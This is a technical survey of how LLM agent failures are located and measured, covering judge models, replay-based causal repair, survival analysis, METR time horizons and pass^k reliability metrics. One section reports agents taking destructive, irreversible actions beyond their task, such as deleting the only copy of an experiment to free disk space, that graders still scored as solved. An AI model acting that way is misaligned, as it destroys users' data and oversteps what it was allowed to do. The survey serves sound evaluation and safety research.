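A model that calls every step correct now gets no credit on a failed run. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, including in science, which its training had not covered. It also helped agents by choosing among several attempts at each task. Success on Terminal-Bench was 90.2% when Scout chose and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. But choosing an attempt only requires judging the run as a whole, so this gain doesn't measure how well Scout locates errors.

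Newer judges score higher on Who&When. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra found the decisive step in 52.4% of the short runs, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long runs, which average 29 steps, with 39.3%. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 50.8% on the short runs and 35.7% on the long ones. There were so few long runs that a single one changed a score by 3.6 percentage points, which makes the ranking on them uncertain.

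Judges often choose a step that is too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call the reason "downstream contamination". A wrong click may look harmless, while the failed attempts to get back from the wrong page look much worse. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step *i* a suspicion score *S*ᵢ and then adds some of the suspicion from later steps that depend on it:

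new score = *S*ᵢ + γ × *B*ᵢ.

*B*ᵢ is a weighted average of the later steps' scores. A later step has more weight if a language model gives more attention to step *i* when processing that later step. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the wrong click has a score of 2 and the steps that depend on it average 6. With γ = 0.5, its new score is 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5, higher than the 4 of a final retry that has no later steps. With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones.

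*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to trace which steps used information from earlier steps. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved a correct table at step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings at step 16, and gave the wrong total at step 19. Tracing the information back from the total led to step 16, which is also the step marked in Who&When.

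| Test | Best method listed | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| TRAVERSE, software engineering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Who&When, all runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 80.3% |

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher partly because its creators inserted the errors. They therefore know which step is wrong, but inserting an error can also leave clues. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), in one part of the benchmark, inserting an error removed the agent's reasoning from every later step. A program that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 99.7% of the runs in that part.

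Guessing by position alone can also score respectably on natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the first step is right in 15.9% of the short Who&When runs, while published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%. The better methods clearly use more than position, but a score means little without such a baseline. Labels can also be wrong, and probably are for some of the Who&When runs that crashed because of a content filter.

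A model used as a judge may contain information about a failure that doesn't appear in its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of small models to find the step where a run went wrong. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of short runs, while a probe found it in 47.6%. But the probe was trained on labeled examples, so it may have learned regularities in the labels as well as information in the model about the failure.

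### Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

A diagnosis can agree with a label and still be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that identifying the cause of a failure requires changing the suspected cause and seeing what happens, because a finished record doesn't show whether an event caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

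Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this idea into a benchmark for judges. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop. After a failed run, a judge chooses one step and proposes a different action. Software restores the state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. Because the agent might succeed on a second try anyway, the researchers also restore the same state and repeat the original action. The score is

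causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action,

with five continuations for each.

In one run, the agent failed because it sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven judges rewrote the email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email, a causal repair of 80 percentage points. Two judges instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised success from zero to three of five. Another judge changed a refund at step 42, which lowered success from three of five to zero. Step 42 is one step away from the most popular choice, so a test that accepts near misses might have counted that judge's answer as correct.

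Across 62 failed runs, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of the 13 judges, at 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth with 42.9 and agreed most with the other judges about which step went wrong. However, none of the differences in causal repair between judges was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The benchmark includes only failures that the agent tends to repeat.

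This method depends on restoring the state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and continued from each with a fixed sequence of actions. With a 20% rate of tool failures, 20 of the restored runs diverged from the original, although the saved states appeared identical. The copies did not include the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed. Five copies of the same state always matched one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once they also saved the position, every restored run matched the original. In this test, the final results were the same even when the runs diverged, but an agent that reacts to a tool failure might have taken a different path.

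### Catching errors during the run

A diagnosis is most useful if it comes before lock-in. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed lock-in. Given only the task's name, it caught 18.2% of the runs that had, and given the main requirements as well, it caught 28.8%. The requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, because without them its actions could look normal. The model flagged less than 9% of failures before lock-in.

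Canale and Soulis let judge models replace one action during a run, before they knew whether it would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on causal repair with hindsight but 30.6 live. It often stepped in early and made the agent read another document, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. Three other models showed no clear difference between live and hindsight repair. How well a model explains failures therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it can prevent them.

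### Is there always a turning point?

In TRAVERSE's larger collection, 588 of the 1,367 failed runs (43%) had no identifiable first mistake, although most work on locating failures assumes that one step decides the outcome. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as diffuse, with several weak decisions adding up, but annotators may also have missed some mistakes. Either way, figures such as the 69.5% that never recovered exclude these runs.

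The missing labels affect other results too. The last step looked correct in about 84% of failed runs in software engineering and computer use. Rahman and colleagues call these silent failures. Diffuse failures, in which every step is labeled correct, are silent by definition and may account for about half of these silent failures.

Some failures have more than one cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. As with the forgotten limit and the old price, correcting only one fault may not save such a run, in which case neither is decisive by itself. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the steps. In an artificial example in which two steps jointly caused the failure, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and a third step almost none.

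Other runs have several steps where a correction would work, like steps 34 and 43 in the email example. If an annotator has to choose one, the choice partly reflects a convention, such as preferring the earliest.

A third problem is that chance affects how a run ends. People label a step "decisive" or "lock-in" after they know the outcome, and they have usually seen only one. When Canale and Soulis went back to a random step in their failed runs and repeated the agent's own action, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, so some of these runs could still have succeeded after that step. To show that a step was decisive, an evaluator would need to continue the run several times from just before and just after it, and find a clear drop in the success rate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only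 11.1% of failures on τ-bench.

Annotators should be able to label a run "no single turning point." For other runs, a range of steps is often easier to justify than an exact step, and it may be enough for a developer to find the fault.

### Harm in runs scored as solved

Searching only failed runs would miss some of the worst steps. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the project, and the grader recorded a success.

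The safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all runs, mostly overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Such actions were rare in solved runs. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them.

Labels for task errors miss much of this harm. Annotators had labeled the step correct for 54% of the unsafe actions, since deleting someone's data may not lead the agent away from its goal. A search for suspicious keywords would have missed 77% of them. Evaluators therefore need to check separately what each run destroyed or changed, even when the run passed.

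## Calculating steps to first failure

Once annotators have marked where each run failed, an evaluator can estimate how many steps an agent usually takes before it fails. Averaging those step numbers gives an underestimate, because the average leaves out every run that didn't fail. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure, since an agent can make its first error long before it fails the task.

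### If every step were independent

Suppose a task takes *N* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The probability of success is then

*p*^*N*.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Its success rate falls below 50% at 69 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right reaches that point at 693 steps, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can handle tasks about ten times as long.

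Wang, Wen and colleagues treat this formula only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and steps depend on one another. Suppose an agent understands the task in 99% of runs and gets every step right, but misunderstands it in the other 1% and gets every step wrong. Each step has a 99% chance of being right, but the agent completes 99% of tasks, however long they are.

Checking can also keep small errors from ruining a long run. By the formula, an agent would need to make fewer than about seven errors per ten million steps to have an even chance of completing a million-step task. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a system that completed a task of that length by splitting it into small pieces, checking for errors locally and taking a vote across several model calls. The formula can still describe such a system if *p* is the chance that a step is right after the checks.

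### Hazard and survival

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, doesn't require the same risk at every step. The hazard *λ*ₜ is the probability that the failure event occurs at step *t*, given that it has not occurred before. Survival *S*_*N* is the probability that it has not occurred by the end of step *N*:

*S*_*N* = (1 − *λ*₁) × (1 − *λ*₂) × … × (1 − *λ*_*N*).

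If the hazard is 10% at step 1, 5% at step 2 and zero at step 3, the probability of surviving all three steps is 0.90 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855. If the hazard is the same at every step, the formula reduces to *p*^*N*, with *p* = 1 − *λ*.

### A worked estimate from ten runs

Suppose an evaluator gives the airline agent a long task ten times, stops each run after 20 steps and records the first step at which the agent breaks a rule. In five runs, the first violation occurs at steps 3, 5, 5, 8 and 12. A server crash ends another run at step 6, and the other four reach step 20 without a violation.

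The crashed run and the four unfinished ones are censored, which means that observation stopped before the event. They still contain information. The crashed run, for example, shows that the agent got through six steps without breaking a rule. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each run for as long as the evaluator could observe it:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ) over all steps *j* up to *t*.

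Here, *d*ⱼ is the number of runs that fail at step *j*, and *n*ⱼ is the number still under observation just before it.

| Step | Runs under observation | Failures | Share that get through | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.583 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.467 |

The crash doesn't lower survival, but it leaves six runs under observation at step 8 instead of seven. Survival at step 20 is 0.467. Counting the crash as a failure would have given 0.40, and counting it as a success, 0.50.

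The median is 12, the first step at which survival is one half or less. The evaluator can't calculate an ordinary mean, because nobody knows when the four unfinished runs would have failed. The usual substitute is the restricted mean, the average number of steps without a failure up to a fixed limit. It equals the area under the survival curve:

3 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.583 + 8 × 0.467 = 12.97 steps.

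Averaging only the five failures gives 6.6 steps, about half as many. A restricted mean depends on its limit, so a fair comparison of two agents uses the same limit for both.

Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate, with a standard 95% interval for survival at step 20 of about 0.14 to 0.79. For runs that cover several tasks, Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend treating each task as a cluster when estimating uncertainty, because steps within a task are correlated.

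The estimate assumes that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to its risk of failure. A random server crash meets this condition, and so does a limit of 20 steps for every run. A token budget may not, because an agent that keeps retrying a failed action uses up its tokens sooner. The same problem arises if a content filter stops runs because of something the agent wrote.

If the event is the first rule violation, a run that reaches the step limit without one is censored. If the event is task failure and the agent had to finish within 20 steps, a run that reaches that limit unfinished has failed.

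### Why finishing the task isn't censoring

Most runs end because the agent has finished. Statisticians call completion a competing event because it prevents the event being studied, here the first failure, from happening.

Suppose that in ten other runs, the agent breaks a rule in three, two at step 4 and one at step 15. It finishes the other seven without breaking a rule, six at step 10 and one at step 18. The actual failure rate is 30%. If the evaluator treats the finished runs as censored, estimated survival is 8/10 after step 4. Only two runs are left at step 15, and one of them fails, so estimated survival drops to 8/10 × 1/2 = 0.4. The evaluator would report a 60% risk of failure, twice the actual rate, because the calculation assumes that the six runs that finished at step 10 would have gone on to fail as often as the two longer ones.

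Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative incidence instead. At each step, the evaluator takes the share of runs that have neither failed nor finished, multiplies it by the hazard and adds up the results. In the example, this gives

1 × 2/10 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.3,

because only 20% of runs are still going before step 15. The hazard at step 15 is still 1/2 among the runs that reach it.

Evaluators should report the hazard and the cumulative incidence together, because they can give different rankings of agents. For example, an agent with a 2% hazard per step that finishes in 10 steps fails in 18% of runs, while an agent with a 1% hazard per step that needs 40 steps fails in 33%.

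### Why the choice of event matters

A three-state model shows how much a run's first error can differ from its first failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues call a run clean while it has no uncorrected error, contaminated while it has one, and failed once the damage is irreversible. The original flight run was contaminated while the agent relied on the old price. If the payment was non-refundable, the run failed when the agent paid.

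At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run fails with probability *b* or returns to clean with probability *r*. Let *T*_clean and *T*_cont be the average numbers of steps until failure from each state. Then

*T*_clean = 1/*q* + *T*_cont

*T*_cont = 1 + *r* × *T*_clean + (1 − *r* − *b*) × *T*_cont.

The first equation says that a clean run lasts 1/*q* steps on average before it becomes contaminated. The second counts one step and then adds the average time from wherever the run is next. Solving them gives

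*T*_clean = 1/*q* + 1/*b* + *r*/(*qb*).

With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, the first error comes after 33 steps on average. Without recovery, failure comes after an average of 33 + 20 = 53 steps. If a contaminated run has a 30% chance of recovery at each step, the average rises to 253 steps. This is because the agent recovers from six of every seven errors, so it makes an average of seven errors, including the one that leads to failure.

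An evaluator who measured only steps to the first error would rate the two agents as equal, although one lasts almost five times as long. A few very long runs raise the averages above the medians, which are 44 steps without recovery and 177 with it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues give the probability of surviving 100 steps for the same *q* and *b*, but don't calculate these averages. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.25 increases survival from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and the probability of ending in the clean state from about 0.05 to about 0.6. Solving the model agrees with their figures, with survival rising from 0.11 to 0.64 and the probability of the clean state from 0.05 to 0.58. At *r* = 0.25, the average time to failure is 220 steps.

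These values are illustrative, not measurements of any agent. In the model, a contaminated run has the same chance of recovery at every step, but a real agent may find recovery harder as it builds more work on the error.

### Survival analysis of a 20-step commitment

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs. They adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a better reward. At each of 20 steps, the agent says whether it waits or eats the marshmallow. Eating earns one point and ends the run, while waiting through all 20 steps earns two.

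The event is the first time the agent eats. All other runs stop at the same step, so no agent can finish early and completion doesn't distort the estimate.

The researchers varied the agent's assigned age and how much it craved the marshmallow, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to ask itself questions before deciding. To measure these effects, they used a discrete-time hazard model:

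log(*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))) = *α*ₜ + *β* × conditions.

Here, *h*(*t*) is the hazard at step *t*, *α*ₜ lets the basic risk differ from step to step, and *β* measures the effect of each condition. The data contain one row per step. For example, a run in which the agent eats at step 5 contributes four rows marked "no event" and one marked "event". A run without the event contributes 20 rows marked "no event".

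Telling the agent it was a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of eating at each step by 8.65. If an adult's chance of eating at a given step were 0.5%, a child's would be about 4.2%. Requiring the agent to question itself multiplied the odds by 1.10. Seeing other agents' choices made no clear difference.

Agents ate the marshmallow in 17.6% of runs, and about a third of these failures came at the first step. The hazard was 6.2% at that step and averaged about 0.7% per step afterwards. The pattern differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a high hazard early in the run and again late.

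Bogdanov and colleagues also report a median of about 17 steps. This can't be the median for all runs, because agents waited until the end in more than 82% of them. The survival curve never fell to one half, so the median for all runs is more than the 20 steps they observed.

The task is also very different from ordinary agent work. The agent makes the same choice at every step, its choices affect only whether the run continues, and the rules explicitly allow it to eat at any time. An agent told to act like a child who craves marshmallows may be following its role when it eats one, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may change the agent's objective. All eight models are well behind current ones, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence about today's agents.

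### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how success changes with task length use human working time instead of agent steps. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and defines the 80% horizon the same way.

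Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR's report, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours at 50%, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the task set contains few very long tasks and the best models solve almost all of it.

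METR has since labeled all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June, but the results could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

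### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay.

Ord argued that this is what one would expect if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, which would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail to do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

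The model also predicts the horizon *T*ₚ for any required success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

The predicted 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. That gives 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the published 15, but 44 minutes for GPT-5, well above the published 25.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the claim of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard rise or fall. In terms of the 50% horizon, it can be written as

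*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*).

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is greater than 1 and falls if *k* is less than 1. The estimate of *k* was significantly below 1 for every agent, usually around 0.6. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but *k* had changed little, so the hazard declined in much the same way.

The table shows what each value of *k* implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

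| Required success rate | Longest task if *k* = 1 | Longest task if *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.6 hours | 14.8 hours |

A falling hazard therefore means better results on long tasks but worse results on short ones than the half-life alone would predict. The choice of curve matters a lot for work that requires 99% reliability. Ord notes that the 99% horizons from METR's own curve are about 20 times as long as those from the Weibull. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, but the available data can't show which is right.

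METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

### A falling hazard can come from mixing tasks

The falling hazard could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025, rather than from agents becoming more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% hazard at every step and the other half have a 1% hazard. The average hazard is 5.5% at step 1. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks and the average is down to 2.2%. After 50 steps, it is 1.1%, even though the hazard on each task has stayed the same.

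METR's data contain strong evidence of such differences. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would get the same result all six times on only about 3% of tasks. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success on a particular task of that length.

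Mixing may also affect the comparison with people. Human success falls more slowly on long tasks, with a *k* of about 0.37. People succeeded on about half of the 90-minute tasks. A constant hazard would therefore predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but people still succeeded on more than 20% of them. People may be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, but Ord notes that the human results combine people of different abilities, which would also make the hazard appear to fall.

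### Human time is not a count of agent steps

METR uses human time to measure how demanding a task is, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. For example, an agent may write a whole program at once, where a person would write and test it piece by piece.

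An evaluator needs the agent's step count to convert human time into a hazard per step. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its two-hour tasks and has a constant hazard. The hazard is 2.3% per step if the agent takes 30 steps per task, and 0.23% if it takes 300.

Time horizons come from comparing tasks of different lengths, whereas a Kaplan–Meier estimate follows each run until it fails. METR's curve shows that agents fail more often on eight-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks, but not when in a run they fail. An agent could fail most eight-hour tasks at the first step because it doesn't know how to begin.

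The number of hours also depends on what counts as one task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide the work. A long task in METR's sense is one whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals another problem.

Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming an even rise. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

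The human times are uncertain too. METR's contractors have little prior knowledge of the tasks, so someone familiar with the work would often be faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of progress is more certain than the length of the horizons.

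### Where hazards rise and fall

The best evidence of a rising hazard comes from experiments that insert errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe one by Sinha and colleagues, who gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy on later steps fell when the researchers put wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, harder steps can't explain the drop.

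Other studies find the same pattern without inserting errors. In repeated runs of the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, a call that departed from the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so, after accounting for the model and the task. An older coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its file edits, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Rahman and colleagues also found that wrong steps tended to follow wrong steps in TRAVERSE, though some of those runs may have been error-prone throughout.

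Long histories may raise the hazard even without an earlier error. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer interaction. The agents still had the information they needed in context, but they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. But a full context doesn't explain every late failure. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, every model had runs that went off course, and these breakdowns didn't coincide with the context filling up.

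The hazard of failure can also rise when nothing about the agent changes. In the three-state model, a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail, so the hazard is zero at the first step. Without recovery, it rises toward 3% per step as more of the surviving runs become contaminated. With a 30% chance of recovery, it levels off at about 0.4%.

Hazards are more likely to fall when the main difficulty comes at the start, as for the models that ate the marshmallow at once. An agent may fail early because it misunderstands the task or lacks a tool it needs, while runs that get past this point may have little trouble. A coding agent could show both patterns, with a high risk while it looks for the right file, a low risk while it edits, and a rising risk if it keeps building on an unnoticed mistake.

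To learn what changes the hazard, an evaluator can vary one feature of a task and keep its goal the same. Wang, Wen and colleagues suggest adding operations whose correct results are known, increasing the number of steps between learning a fact and using it, or inserting a false statement at a chosen step. For the airline agent, an evaluator could put 5 or 50 harmless steps between the price search and the payment without changing the fare. If the agent made more errors after 50 steps, the evaluator could attribute the increase to the delay rather than to a harder booking.

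## Repeating runs and disturbing the conditions

Repeating a task under the same conditions shows how often an agent passes it, which a single run can't show. Evaluators can also change conditions that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request, and check whether the agent still succeeds.

### What one run per task hides

One run of each task can give a fair estimate of the average success rate, because lucky passes and unlucky failures tend to cancel out, but it is a much poorer guide to individual tasks. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks for which a benchmark had already recorded a result. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of the tasks gave varying results. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to do worse when repeated and those with a recorded failure tended to do better, so the average over all tasks barely moved. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every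 time.

### All *k* attempts must succeed

Yao and colleagues introduced the reliability metric pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. It is the probability that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o passed about 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It rises as *k* grows, while pass^k falls. *BC-Bench* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, leaves out pass@k because engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than about whether one of many retries succeeds. But pass@k is useful if a program can check every attempt and discard the bad ones.

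If an agent's true success rate on a task is *p* and its runs are independent, pass^k for that task is *p*^*k*. Evaluators don't know *p*, so they run the task *n* times, count the *c* successes and calculate

estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The result is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For example, five runs form ten pairs. If four of the runs succeeded, six pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 0.6. With five runs and *k* = 5, the benchmark's score is simply the share of tasks that the agent passed all five times.

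Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* is simpler, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* shows that this overestimates pass^*k* on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each run, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and the evaluator runs the task twice. The shortcut gives 1 if both runs succeed, 0.25 if one does and 0 if neither does. The probability-weighted average is 0.375.

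Evaluators also have to calculate pass^k for each task before they average. Suppose an agent always passes one task and passes another 60% of the time. Its average success rate is 0.8, and its mean pass^5 is

(1.0⁵ + 0.6⁵) / 2 = (1 + 0.078) / 2 = 0.54.

Calculating 0.8⁵ instead gives 0.33, which would be correct only if the agent had an 80% success rate on both tasks.

*ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations research tasks, shows the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 39.6% of its runs on the 32 easy tasks. Cubing that rate predicts that it would pass about 6% of the tasks in all three runs, but it passed seven, or 22%. It passed 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one in all three runs.

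*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that pass^k can also differ from *p*^*k* because runs may not be independent. If an outside service is down for an hour, for example, every run in that hour may fail. Evaluators who do all their runs in one session may therefore misjudge how much results vary from week to week.

Using both measures can show what training has changed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning on the business tasks of Thinkingbox. Success on a single attempt rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in the five business areas, but pass@20 hardly changed. The training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve. The gain was uneven, and the observed success rate rose on 69 of 104 banking tasks but fell on 28.

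### Scoring consistency

An agent that always fails a task has a pass^k of zero, although its behavior is perfectly repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure repeatability separately from success, so they defined outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the observed success rate on a task. An agent that passes four of five runs has *p* = 0.8 and a consistency of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

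| Runs passed out of five | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect outcome consistency score for it, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. In the overall results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which continues the project online, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another agent succeeds 71.1% of the time and has a consistency of 0.71.

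With only five runs, unpredictable agents also score slightly higher than they should. An agent with a 50% success rate on every task should score zero, but with five runs it averages 0.2 because some tasks come out 5–0 or 4–1 by chance. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, so it measured only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Its scores aren't comparable with those from the current version.

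The formula also helps interpret agreement rates. *LEAF* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, repeated cases that an agent had failed. Two runs of the same case had the same outcome 90% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for Sonnet 5.5. *LEAF* calls this high reproducibility, but two coin flips would agree 50% of the time by chance. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one converts it to the consistency scale, giving 0.80 for Opus and 0.44 for Sonnet.

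Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order each time. One score compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the airline agent searches twice, asks the customer and books in one run, but asks, searches twice and books in the next. The action counts are identical, so the first score is 1. Each run has four actions, and turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Real agents also chose similar actions across runs but varied the order.

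A final score measures how consistently an agent uses resources such as money and time. It divides the standard deviation of each resource across runs by its mean, averages the results and raises *e* to the negative of that average. If the average is 0.5, the score is *e*^−0.5, or about 0.61.

### Changing what shouldn't matter

Rabanser and colleagues define robustness as

accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions,

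with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They tested three kinds of change:

- **Wording:** GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the way people really type, with abbreviations, fragments and typos.
- **Format:** tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or used different parameter names.
- **Faults:** calls to tools could fail with errors such as timeouts or server errors.

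Most agents coped well with faults and new formats, but their sensitivity to wording varied widely, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than a rephrased request.

The fault test may have been too easy. The software started a fault on 20% of calls, but the published pseudocode shows that it then retried the call itself up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see a failure on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. If the software ran as written, an agent that made ten calls had about a 19% chance of seeing any failure. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents handle failures well.

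### Does the agent know when it has failed?

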